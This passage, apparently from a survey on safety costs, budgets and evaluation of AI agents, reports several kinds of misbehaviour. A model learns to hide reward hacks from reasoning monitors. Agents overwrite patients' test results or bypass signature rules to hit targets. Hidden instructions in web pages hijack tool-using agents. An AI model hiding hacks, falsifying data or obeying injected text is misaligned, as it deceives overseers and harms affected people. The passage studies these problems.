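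For example, a call that costs 10 units and works half the time has an expected cost of 20, as does one that costs 15 and works three-quarters of the time. A plan consisting of these two calls has an expected cost of 40. INTENT lets the agent proceed if it has 45 units left, but if it has only 35, INTENT blocks the proposed call and shows the agent the simulated plan so that it can find a cheaper one. The operator can multiply the estimate by a risk factor, and a factor of 0.8 would lower it to 32 and allow the plan. An estimate that is too low can leave the task unfinished, but it can't make the agent exceed the budget, because INTENT also blocks any call that costs more than the agent has left.

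The test used 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and random tool prices between 5 and 50. When the prompt stated the prices and its spending so far, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, stayed within budget on 67.2% of tasks and passed 30.9%. With INTENT, it stayed within budget on every task and passed 63.8%, and its average spending on tools fell from 43.4 to 24.9 units. With three other enforcement methods, it also never exceeded the budget but passed only 45% to 53% of tasks, so INTENT's planning improved the pass rate beyond what a hard limit achieved.

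This budget doesn't count the tokens INTENT itself uses. GPT-4.1 mini and the planner together used about three times as many tokens as the model did with price information alone. The extra tokens are worthwhile if the tools are expensive, but not if tokens are the main cost.

The paper argues that training is the wrong approach when prices and tool quality keep changing, because the agent would need frequent retraining. Lamb and colleagues' results weaken this argument a little, since their agents adapted to new budgets given in the prompt, but whether agents could adapt to new prices in the same way is untested. INTENT also needs training, because its simulator learns from records of earlier tool use, though a few thousand records were enough for strong results. Updating this smaller model takes less compute than retraining the agent, but it still requires fresh data when new tools appear.

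### Searching a tree of partial answers

*Spend Less, Reason Better* uses search instead. Its system keeps a tree of partial solutions, and the same language model both proposes the next steps and scores how much each one has helped. The system picks a partial solution to continue at random, with probability proportional to

value^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, taking whichever of tokens or tool calls is scarcer. Suppose two partial solutions have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, the system picks the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the share rises to 94%. The search starts broadly and narrows as the budget runs out. If the tool calls run out before the system has any answer, it makes the model answer from the most promising partial solution.

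The paper tested the tree search on four sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The comparison method made independent attempts until the budget ran out and took the most common answer. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the tree search answered 33.8% of questions exactly right using 5 tool calls, compared with 33.4% for independent attempts using 20.

The benefit of tree search depended on how it chose its next step. At a budget of 10 calls, independent attempts scored 26.8%, while a tree search that chose at random scored 21.5% because it spread its calls across unpromising branches. Adding the value scores raised the result to 30.9%, and adding the budget-dependent exponent raised it to 38.8%.

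The paper also proves that, with a large enough budget, the search reaches an answer with any desired probability below 1. The proof assumes that some path makes measurable progress at every step. It defines success as a high enough score from the model's own evaluation, so a successful answer may still be wrong. The required budget can be very large. If values range from 0.1 to 1, the search keeps up to ten candidates, the exponent never exceeds 4 and the path has three steps, the bound for 95% probability is about 1.3 million expansions. The experiments allowed at most 20 tool calls, so the evidence for the method comes from its test scores.

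## Experiments where the environment reports no safety cost

A simulator can compute a robot's distance from a hazard, and a meter can count tokens, but no instrument measures whether an email, a deleted file or an answer did harm. If an assistant deletes 40 files, the operating system records 40 deletions, whether the files were temporary copies or the only copies of a company's accounts. Someone therefore has to supply the safety cost before an algorithm can keep it under a limit.

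Researchers have derived a safety cost from paid raters, other models, experts' demonstrations, written instructions, and general rules about what an agent should leave unchanged. An agent trained on any of these learns to lower the cost it receives, so how safely it behaves depends on how closely that cost matches the actual harm.

### Costs learned from human labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score becomes the reward for training a language model. Because there is only one score, the raters have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. If the prompt asks for help with a murder, for example, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less safe.

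*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Separate questions also made the raters more consistent, with agreement of 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

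The safety labels fix the zero point of the cost. If the cost model gives an answer a score of C, its estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful is

1/(1 + e^(−C))

A score of 0 means even odds that an answer is harmful, 5 means a probability of about 99.3%, and −10 means about 0.005%. Unlike simulator costs, which are never negative, these scores are often below zero. They also don't measure the amount of harm, so a score of 10 does not mean twice the harm of a score of 5. A score far below zero mostly means that the model assigns a very low probability to the answer being harmful.

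The rest of Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average cost under a limit. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every answer, but replaced this with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning offered no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter version.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Each round used new answers, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of answers that raters considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and both human raters and GPT-4 found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective but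 worsened the other. GPT-4 judged weights of 1 and 2 to be better than these, but still worse than the multiplier.

The cost model was less accurate than these results suggest. On test data, it matched the raters' safety labels 96% of the time in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, when the data included the harder prompts. The experiment also covered only single answers to single prompts, so harm could not build up as it might over a long task.

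### Refusals that offset harmful answers

When costs can be negative, safe answers can offset harmful ones under a limit on average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is almost certainly harmful. With these two costs, a model could give the harmful answer to two-thirds of its prompts and still meet the limit.

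The delivery robot's long trips similarly offset its short ones, but those trips had a hazard cost of exactly zero. Here, an obviously harmless refusal gets more credit than one that is only probably harmless, and that credit offsets harm done to someone else.

Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a harmless answer counts as zero however confident the cost model is. In the example, the average becomes (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, and the penalty rises. During training, the algorithm sorts each batch of answers. Answers with a cost of zero or less affect only the helpfulness part of the update. For the others, the algorithm maximises

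(helpfulness − λ × cost)/(1 + λ)

so at λ = 3, a quarter of the weight is on helpfulness and three-quarters on cost. Unlike a multiplier, λ never falls. It rises after any batch that contains an unsafe answer, until it reaches a cap. Peng and colleagues avoid an ordinary multiplier because the duality theorem needs a policy strictly below the limit, and max(C, 0) can't average less than zero.

For two starting models, the table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first three columns of numbers come from learned reward and cost models, and the last comes from GPT-4.

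| Starting model and training | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Answers with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
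| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

In Safe RLHF's Llama result, low-cost answers compensated for those that exceeded the cost limit of 0. The mean cost was well below the limit, but 23% of answers were above it.

RePO's higher scores don't prove that compensation was the whole problem, because its penalty never relaxes and so puts more weight on safety throughout training. Its mean cost was also lower. In a second, more convincing experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit left the number of unsafe answers high, while RePO reduced it.

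The gap between the last two columns matters more for anyone using a learned cost. The 96% comes from the same family of cost models that RePO trained against, while GPT-4 rated only 72% of RePO's answers safe. The GPT-4 evaluation also used different prompts, which were apparently harder because the untrained model scored lower on them too. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the policy overfit to its cost model. But an evaluator who had only the 96% would think RePO had nearly solved the problem.

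*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for limiting the average cost rather than the cost of every answer, because a limit on every answer forces training to concentrate on the worst violation, which makes the result brittle. Its method applies a fixed penalty to max(average cost − limit, 0). Because it averages the costs before taking the maximum, the penalty is zero for the answers with costs of −10 and 5.

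The objection applies to a strict limit on every answer, but in practice RePO averages the amounts by which answers exceed the limit instead of optimizing for the single worst case. A better argument for using a plain average of the scores is that cost models make mistakes. If one harmless answer in seven has a positive score, RePO pushes the model away from all of those misscored answers, whereas a plain average lets some errors cancel. An operator has to decide whether unnecessary refusals or uncaught harmful answers are worse.

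Other successors keep the learned cost but change the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets even its limit on average cost, and proposes a limit that holds with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. None of these changes makes the cost model more accurate, so a 95% guarantee about its scores may not hold for actual safety costs if the scores are wrong.

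### Agents that search and use tools

An agent with tools can cause harm before it writes its answer. For example, it may send a dangerous query to a search engine and then refuse the request. A cost based only on the final text would not count the query.

*SafeSearch* (2025) adds a small reward term for the safety of each query to a larger one for the final answer. The PPO version gives the answer's safety a weight of 0.5 and queries a weight of 0.01, while the GRPO version gives the answer's safety a weight of 0.1. These are fixed penalties and bonuses rather than limits, and they need a different setting for each algorithm. The training set also included 79,168 ordinary questions to keep the agent good at searching.

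On three sets of harmful requests, the trained agent used the search engine in only 21.8%, 4.9% and 8.5% of its outputs, so part of its safety may come from not searching. In one example from the paper, the agent trained without the query term sent an unsafe query and then gave a harmful answer, while the full version sent a safe query and answered constructively. This single example illustrates how the term works but doesn't show how often it helps. The designers also rewarded the agent for being helpful when a request is harmful, since it could otherwise score well on safety by refusing everything.

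Training for the task alone can undo earlier safety training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models searched less safely when reinforcement learning rewarded only accurate answers. They sometimes kept sending harmful queries right after a refusal. A penalty based on the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, restored much of the safety with little loss of accuracy. Because the penalty came from the model being trained, nobody had to label every query.

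*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks that reach an agent through its tools, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. The system classifies user requests and tool responses as benign, malicious or sensitive, and the agent trains in a sandbox with simulated tools, where it can make mistakes safely. Sha and colleagues report much better resistance to attacks with little loss on benign tasks. The safety cost now depends on a classification that the designers wrote. The sensitive cases are the hard ones, because whether an action such as deleting a file is right depends on whether the owner or a web page asked for it.

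Robots that take instructions in words have a related problem, because camera images do not come with a hazard cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a robot on episodes generated by a learned world model, and estimates a task reward and a safety cost for each episode. It compares episodes in groups, as GRPO does, but scales reward and cost separately before combining them with a multiplier.

Suppose four attempts have these results.

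| Attempt | Reward | Cost | Scaled after combining | Scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds safely | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Succeeds unsafely | 1 | 20 | −0.95 | 0.5 |
| Fails safely | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| Fails unsafely | 0 | 20 | −1.05 | −1.5 |

The fourth column gives the reward minus the full cost, normalized by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Success hardly affects these values because cost varies 20 times as much as reward. In the last column, reward and cost are scaled separately before being combined with a multiplier of 0.5, which leaves a clear incentive to do the task. If unsafe attempts keep the average cost above the limit, the multiplier rises, and once it passes 1, a safe failure ranks above an unsafe success.

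Separate scaling can exaggerate small risks. If the unsafe attempts had a cost of 0.02 instead of 20, the last column would be the same. The multiplier would eventually fall if the average cost stayed under the limit, but until then the robot would give trivial differences in cost as much weight as serious ones. Because both the episodes and the costs come from learned estimates, a hazard missing from the world model also never enters training.

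### Costs inferred from demonstrations

People who know a site's rules can sometimes demonstrate a safe route more easily than they can write a cost function. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains agents from such demonstrations with a method named SafeQIL. The experiments use simulated robots. The researchers can see the hazard cost but the learner can't, so the researchers can check what the learner inferred.

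In one task, SafeQIL and two other methods that learn from demonstrations reduced the safety cost by about 91% compared with an agent trained only on the task. SafeQIL kept 46% of that agent's reward, and the other two kept 14% and 20%. In a task where a car robot pushes an object, the agent trained only on the task had a cost of 245. SAC-GAIL, one of the other two methods, reduced the cost to 88 and still earned a slightly positive reward. SafeQIL reduced it further, to 57, but according to the paper, SAC-GAIL had the better trade-off between cost and reward.

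A cost of 57 is a large improvement but still more than double the limit of 25 that many benchmarks use. Demonstrations don't include a cost limit, so the learner has to guess how much danger the expert would have accepted. They can also leave the hazard unclear, since a driver who always takes the long route to the depot may be avoiding a danger zone or may just prefer that route.

### Limits stated in words

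An operator may find it easier to write a safety rule in ordinary English, such as "never enter the lobby with muddy wheels", than to express it as a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach and introduced HazardWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent collects objects in a grid world, or steers a simulated robot, while following a written safety rule.

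Some rules cap how often the agent may touch a hazard such as lava. Others set a minimum distance from a hazard, or forbid one kind of ground after the agent has touched another. Rules about order require memory of what the agent has touched, because its current position alone does not determine whether a move is allowed. For example, entering a lobby may have no safety cost for a clean robot but a high one for a muddy robot.

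Their system pairs an interpreter with a policy. The interpreter processes the rule and the agent's surroundings, marks the places that the rule restricts, and estimates how many violations the rule allows. The policy then receives this map and number along with its usual observations. This split lets the agent use a newly worded rule without relearning the whole task. Yang, Hu and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of earlier approaches and 1.8 times fewer violations, though they add that the tasks remained hard in absolute terms.

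HazardWorld only partly removes the need for the environment to report a cost. The simulator still records when the agent touches lava, and the interpreter learns what the words mean from these records. An email assistant told to "avoid upsetting customers" has no such records to learn from.

Plain language can also leave the unit of cost unclear. The delivery robot's short route enters the hazard zone once and spends three steps there, so "Enter the hazard zone at most once" allows that route if the cost counts visits but forbids it if the cost counts steps. A designer who writes the constraint as a formula has to choose one.

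### Penalties for hazards nobody listed

All of these methods need someone to have thought of the hazard, or at least to have avoided it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead discourages the agent from changing what it could do later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli set it out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). In its simplest form, the reward for taking action a in state s is

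task reward − λ × average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Each Q_i is the highest return the agent could still expect on some other goal i, known as an auxiliary goal. The formula compares this value after action a with the value after doing nothing for one step. The auxiliary goals can be random, and the agent never has to pursue them.

Suppose a crate stands in the delivery robot's way, and the only auxiliary goal is to have the crate next to the door, worth 10 points. Pushing the crate into a corner saves 2 points of travel, but the robot can't get it out again, so the attainable value falls from 10 to 0. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 5, so the robot goes round, even though nobody listed crates as fragile or corners as dangerous. If it could slide the crate aside and later push it back, losing only half a point, the penalty would be 0.25 and sliding the crate would be worthwhile.

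Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on a larger scale in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but it can wreck others on the way, and a small disturbance can spread. They compressed images of the grid into a few numbers, generated one random reward function of those numbers, and trained a network to estimate how well the agent could do on it. Preserving the agent's ability to earn this one random reward was enough to avoid many side effects while still completing the tasks, with modest overhead.

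Surprisingly, one meaningless goal worked. This is plausibly because wrecking a pattern changes which future grids the agent can reach, which affects the value of almost any goal. But the formula does not guarantee this effect. If the robot's only auxiliary goal concerned the lights in the depot, it would receive no penalty for pushing the crate into the corner.

The main objection is that the same penalty discourages useful changes. Suppose a fallen branch blocks the way to a shed, and another auxiliary goal, also worth 10 points, is to reach the shed. If the penalty uses this goal, clearing the branch raises the attainable value from 0 to 10, and with λ = 0.5 the robot again loses 5 points. If clearing the branch earns 4 points, the robot leaves it there.

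A smaller weight can help. At λ = 0.3, both penalties are 3, so the robot clears the branch for 4 points but doesn't trap the crate for 2. But if the rewards were swapped, no weight would produce the right choice in both cases.

Designers could penalise only losses of ability, which would remove the penalty for clearing the branch. Turner and colleagues also count gains because some are dangerous, such as when an agent disables its own off switch and becomes better able to reach nearly any goal. The formula penalises that kind of gain and a cleared path alike, and it similarly fails to separate harmful losses from harmless ones. A penalty on irreversible actions would discourage sending an apology as well as leaking a password, because neither can be unsent.

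### A penalty on the written reasoning

Designers often can't measure a harm but can measure something that usually comes with it. Suppose the delivery robot's operator has no hazard sensor and relies on the robot's own log, and training can affect what the robot writes there. The operator subtracts 3 points for every logged step in the hazard zone. If the robot logs all three of its steps in the zone, the short route scores 12 − 9 = 3, which is less than the long route's 6. But the short route scores 12 if the robot logs none of them, so the highest-scoring policy is to drive through the zone without logging it.

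Google found a similar effect in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on that model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as rigging a test instead of fixing the program.

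According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. In that case, the shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

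Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. However, the comparison covers only two small runs and does not show how large the effect would be in a bigger model or with a different penalty.

Penalizing a sign of harm can reduce the harm, but it also rewards the agent for hiding the sign, which is often easier. The penalty on internal activations in the search experiment could fail this way if training changed the activations without making the searches safer. A learned cost model has the same weakness because it scores how harmful an answer looks.

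Penalising the shortcut itself is safer when a program can detect it, for instance by checking whether the agent edited the tests. When no such check exists, developers can keep at least one sign of harm out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. Google could count the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention only because it could compare the reasoning with evidence from the solutions.

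## Tests of finished agents: success rates compared with cost and violations

Evaluators can test a finished agent without knowing how its developers trained it. They run it on a fixed set of tasks and record how many it completes, how much it spends and which rules it breaks. The agent with the highest success rate often spends more and breaks more rules than other agents, and sometimes a much cheaper agent succeeds just as often.

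### Expensive agents and simple ones

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed that accuracy alone can be misleading on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared three published agents, which debugged their own code, reflected on failures or explored alternative solutions, with some very simple agents they built themselves. One, called "warming", asked the model again if its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem, up to five times, with slightly more random output each time. Another, called "escalation", started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

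Warming was about as accurate as the best of the published agents. Of those agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The papers introducing them did not present cost as a main result, so readers could easily credit reflection or planning for gains that may have come from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques may still help on harder programming tasks. Retrying also works unusually well on HumanEval because the agent can stop once its code passes the example tests, and many real tasks have no such tests.

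They also showed that some spending does not improve accuracy. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, they searched for prompts with fewer and shorter worked examples. These prompts cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

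The Pareto frontier described earlier for training objectives works for accuracy and cost too. Suppose an operator can choose among five agents.

| Agent | Mean cost per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40% |
| B | $0.40 | 46% |
| C | $0.50 | 60% |
| D | $2.00 | 58% |
| E | $5.00 | 61% |

D is off the frontier because C is both cheaper and more successful. No single agent is both cheaper and more successful than B, but sending a random quarter of tasks to A and the rest to C matches B's mean cost of $0.40 and raises the success rate to 55%. B is therefore off the frontier too, which leaves A, C and E.

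An agent on the frontier can still be a poor choice. Over 100 tasks, E costs $450 more than C and completes one more task, so choosing E over C makes sense only if the extra success is worth at least $450.

### A leaderboard with prices

The same group built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) around this idea. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model by token price, was on it for seven.

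Higher reasoning settings didn't reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting in 36 cases, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Some of these results may be due to chance, since a single task can change accuracy by more than two percentage points on a small benchmark.

The public website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* now lists 26,597 attempts. Its latest results are for models from late 2025, because the team has paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability. The website gives the cost of a whole benchmark run. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, every score is a multiple of 1/45, which implies 45 tasks. The table gives the cost per task and per success, calculated from that number and figures on the leaderboard and Princeton's *Claude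 Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* pages. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and control logic.

| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $1.94 | $2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 62.2% | $1.52 | $2.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $9.16 | $17.93 |
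| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $3.76 | $8.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $7.37 | $17.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HAL Generalist | 33.3% | $2.83 | $8.49 |

Changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of the two Opus models. With CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 was more accurate, but with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 was far ahead. Opus 4.5 was also more accurate with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and cost about half as much. The accuracy figures need care, because the top score rose from 77.8% to 95.5% after the team fixed some grading errors by hand.

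On other benchmarks, some agents with the same score differ widely in cost. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, one agent scored 9.2% for $111.11 and another did so for $1.74.

These rankings can also change when a supplier changes its prices. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured tokens, but in only one when they measured dollars. A leaderboard that publishes token counts as well as prices lets operators recalculate the frontier when prices change.

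Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* compares a performance score with the median cost per task for models from late 2026.

| Model, at maximum effort | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +5.13% | $0.19 |

Astra scored higher than Sol but cost more than five times as much. If the median costs per task were means, sending 62% of tasks to Opus and 38% to Sol would cost the same as Astra and score about 17.8%, so Astra would not be on the cost-success frontier. But the tasks that cost more than the median may cost much more, so an operator predicting a monthly bill should ask for the mean.

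### Why a larger tool allowance went unused

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested whether search agents give better answers when allowed more tool calls. Each agent had equal but separate limits on searches and on opening web pages. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

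| Agent | Allowance per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Ordinary | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the allowance from 30 to 100 calls added less than half a search per question on average. The ordinary agent stopped when it judged that it had a good enough answer or was stuck, and it had no information about how many calls remained. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, but repeated runs at the larger allowance varied by around 1.2 points, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

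Budget Tracker gives the agent brief advice at the start and, after every tool response, the number of calls used and remaining. With an allowance of 10 calls, an agent using the tracker matched the accuracy of the ordinary agent with an allowance of 100, at 31% lower cost. But it cost 31% more than the ordinary agent with the same allowance of 10, because it used more of its allowed calls. The tracker therefore helps an agent get more from its allowance, but an operator who wants to spend less also has to lower the allowance.

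In their training experiments, Lamb and colleagues gave untrained models similar information, but the models still managed their budgets badly. Those models were much smaller, and the researchers measured whether they finished within budget on their own, whereas Liu and colleagues enforced the allowance and measured accuracy.

The second system, BATS, adds a plan that the agent updates as it works and a check on each proposed answer. If an answer fails the check, the agent decides whether to continue with the same approach or try another, depending on how much of its allowance remains. With up to 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass the check reached 18.7%, so about half of the gain came from further attempts after an answer had passed.

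BATS uses more of its allowance than the ordinary agent, so that comparison is uneven. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared BATS with a method that makes independent attempts until it has used up the same allowance, then takes the most common answer. BATS was more accurate at every allowance they tried, at a similar or lower cost.

### Successes that break rules

Cost per success still treats all failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues point out that most web benchmarks would give a score of zero both to an agent that gives up on a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card number while failing at it. When they searched their agents' logs, they found an agent booking flights with the wrong credit card, among other actions that would be serious mistakes for a real customer.

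*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, grades correctness and safety separately. Apart from 11 unresolved cases, its 84,600 attempts divide as follows.

| | Met the safety criteria | Failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36,301 | 4,560 |
| Incorrect | 33,858 | 9,870 |

The agents completed 48.3% of attempts correctly, but only 42.9% both correctly and safely. About one in nine correct attempts failed a safety criterion, compared with more than one in five incorrect attempts. Over two-thirds of the safety failures were in attempts that also failed the task, so checking only the successful attempts for safety would miss most of them. The totals don't separate failures caused by the agent from those caused by the surrounding software.

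*SkillHarness* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, defines "completion under policy" as the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule. It interprets a large gap between this number and the plain success rate as a sign that the agent is safe but ineffective. This seems backward, because the gap is the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule. An agent that stayed safe by doing nothing would score zero on both measures and have no gap.

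A combined score also counts stopping to ask for permission as a failure, the same as doing damage. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents harmless requests with risky consequences, therefore separates safe completion, deferral to the user and unsafe action. It runs each task five times and counts the task as safe only if all five attempts are safe. An agent with an independent 95% chance of acting safely on each attempt would pass only about 77% of tasks.

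Safety rankings partly resemble success rankings. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compared robot policies that follow written instructions and found a Kendall correlation of 0.53 between success and safety. Ignoring ties, an operator who chose between two policies by success rate alone would therefore pick the less safe one about a quarter of the time.

The Princeton group now reports safety too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) bases its safety score on how well an agent follows rules and how severe any harm is. Princeton University's *Methodology* page leaves this score out of the overall reliability average, which covers consistency, predictability and robustness, so high consistency can't make up for broken rules. The university's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists accuracy of 62.8%, reliability of 0.79 and safety of 1.00 on one benchmark. On another, accuracy and reliability are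 higher, at 79.5% and 0.89, but safety is lower, at 0.96.

### Pressure to reach a target

Some tests deliberately create a conflict between success and rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has 40 scenarios in which an agent works at a command line toward a numerical target. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but the database has only 30, plus 25 others whose test results are slightly too high. One model described those 25 results as data entry errors and overwrote them with lower values.

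Each scenario has two versions. The "mandated" version instructs the agent to reach the target, while the "incentivized" version only states that the target matters. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, except that none scored its own runs. A median score of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. The table shows 6 of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Incentivized | Mandated | Mean severity |
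|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% | 1.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 1.82 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% | 2.56 |

Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest violation rate of the 12 models but the third-highest mean severity. Negligence scores below 3, so it raises the mean without counting as a violation. Whether Llama looks safer than GPT-5.5 therefore depends on whether an operator worries more about deliberate misconduct or negligence.

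Li and colleagues found that newer models were not consistently safer than their predecessors. The violation rate rose in four product families and fell in five. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but these covered only 40 scenarios, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate across similar scenarios is 8.8%.

Li and colleagues say their benchmark can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen in real use or to support causal claims about training. Every scenario includes a strong temptation, and many have loopholes that the researchers left open on purpose. The models also differ in size, data and training methods, so Grok's high rate could come from rewards for task success, weaker safety training or something else.

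### Agents told to keep going

A newer benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), changes one condition at a time. It has 97 scenarios set in seven imaginary organisations, and 12 open models were tested on them in a total of 13,968 runs. In the scenarios that have a rule, the agent can finish the task only by breaking the rule. For example, a research payment needs two signatures but has only one, and nobody is available to give the second. The agent should do what it can and then report that the payment is waiting.

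The researchers put the rule either in the user's request or in an internal document, where the agent had to find it. They also ran each task with and without persistence. In the persistent runs, they instructed the agent to finish the work and, if it stopped early, sent an automated message telling it to continue, up to six times. Software checked whether the agent had changed the item that the rule protected.

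| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

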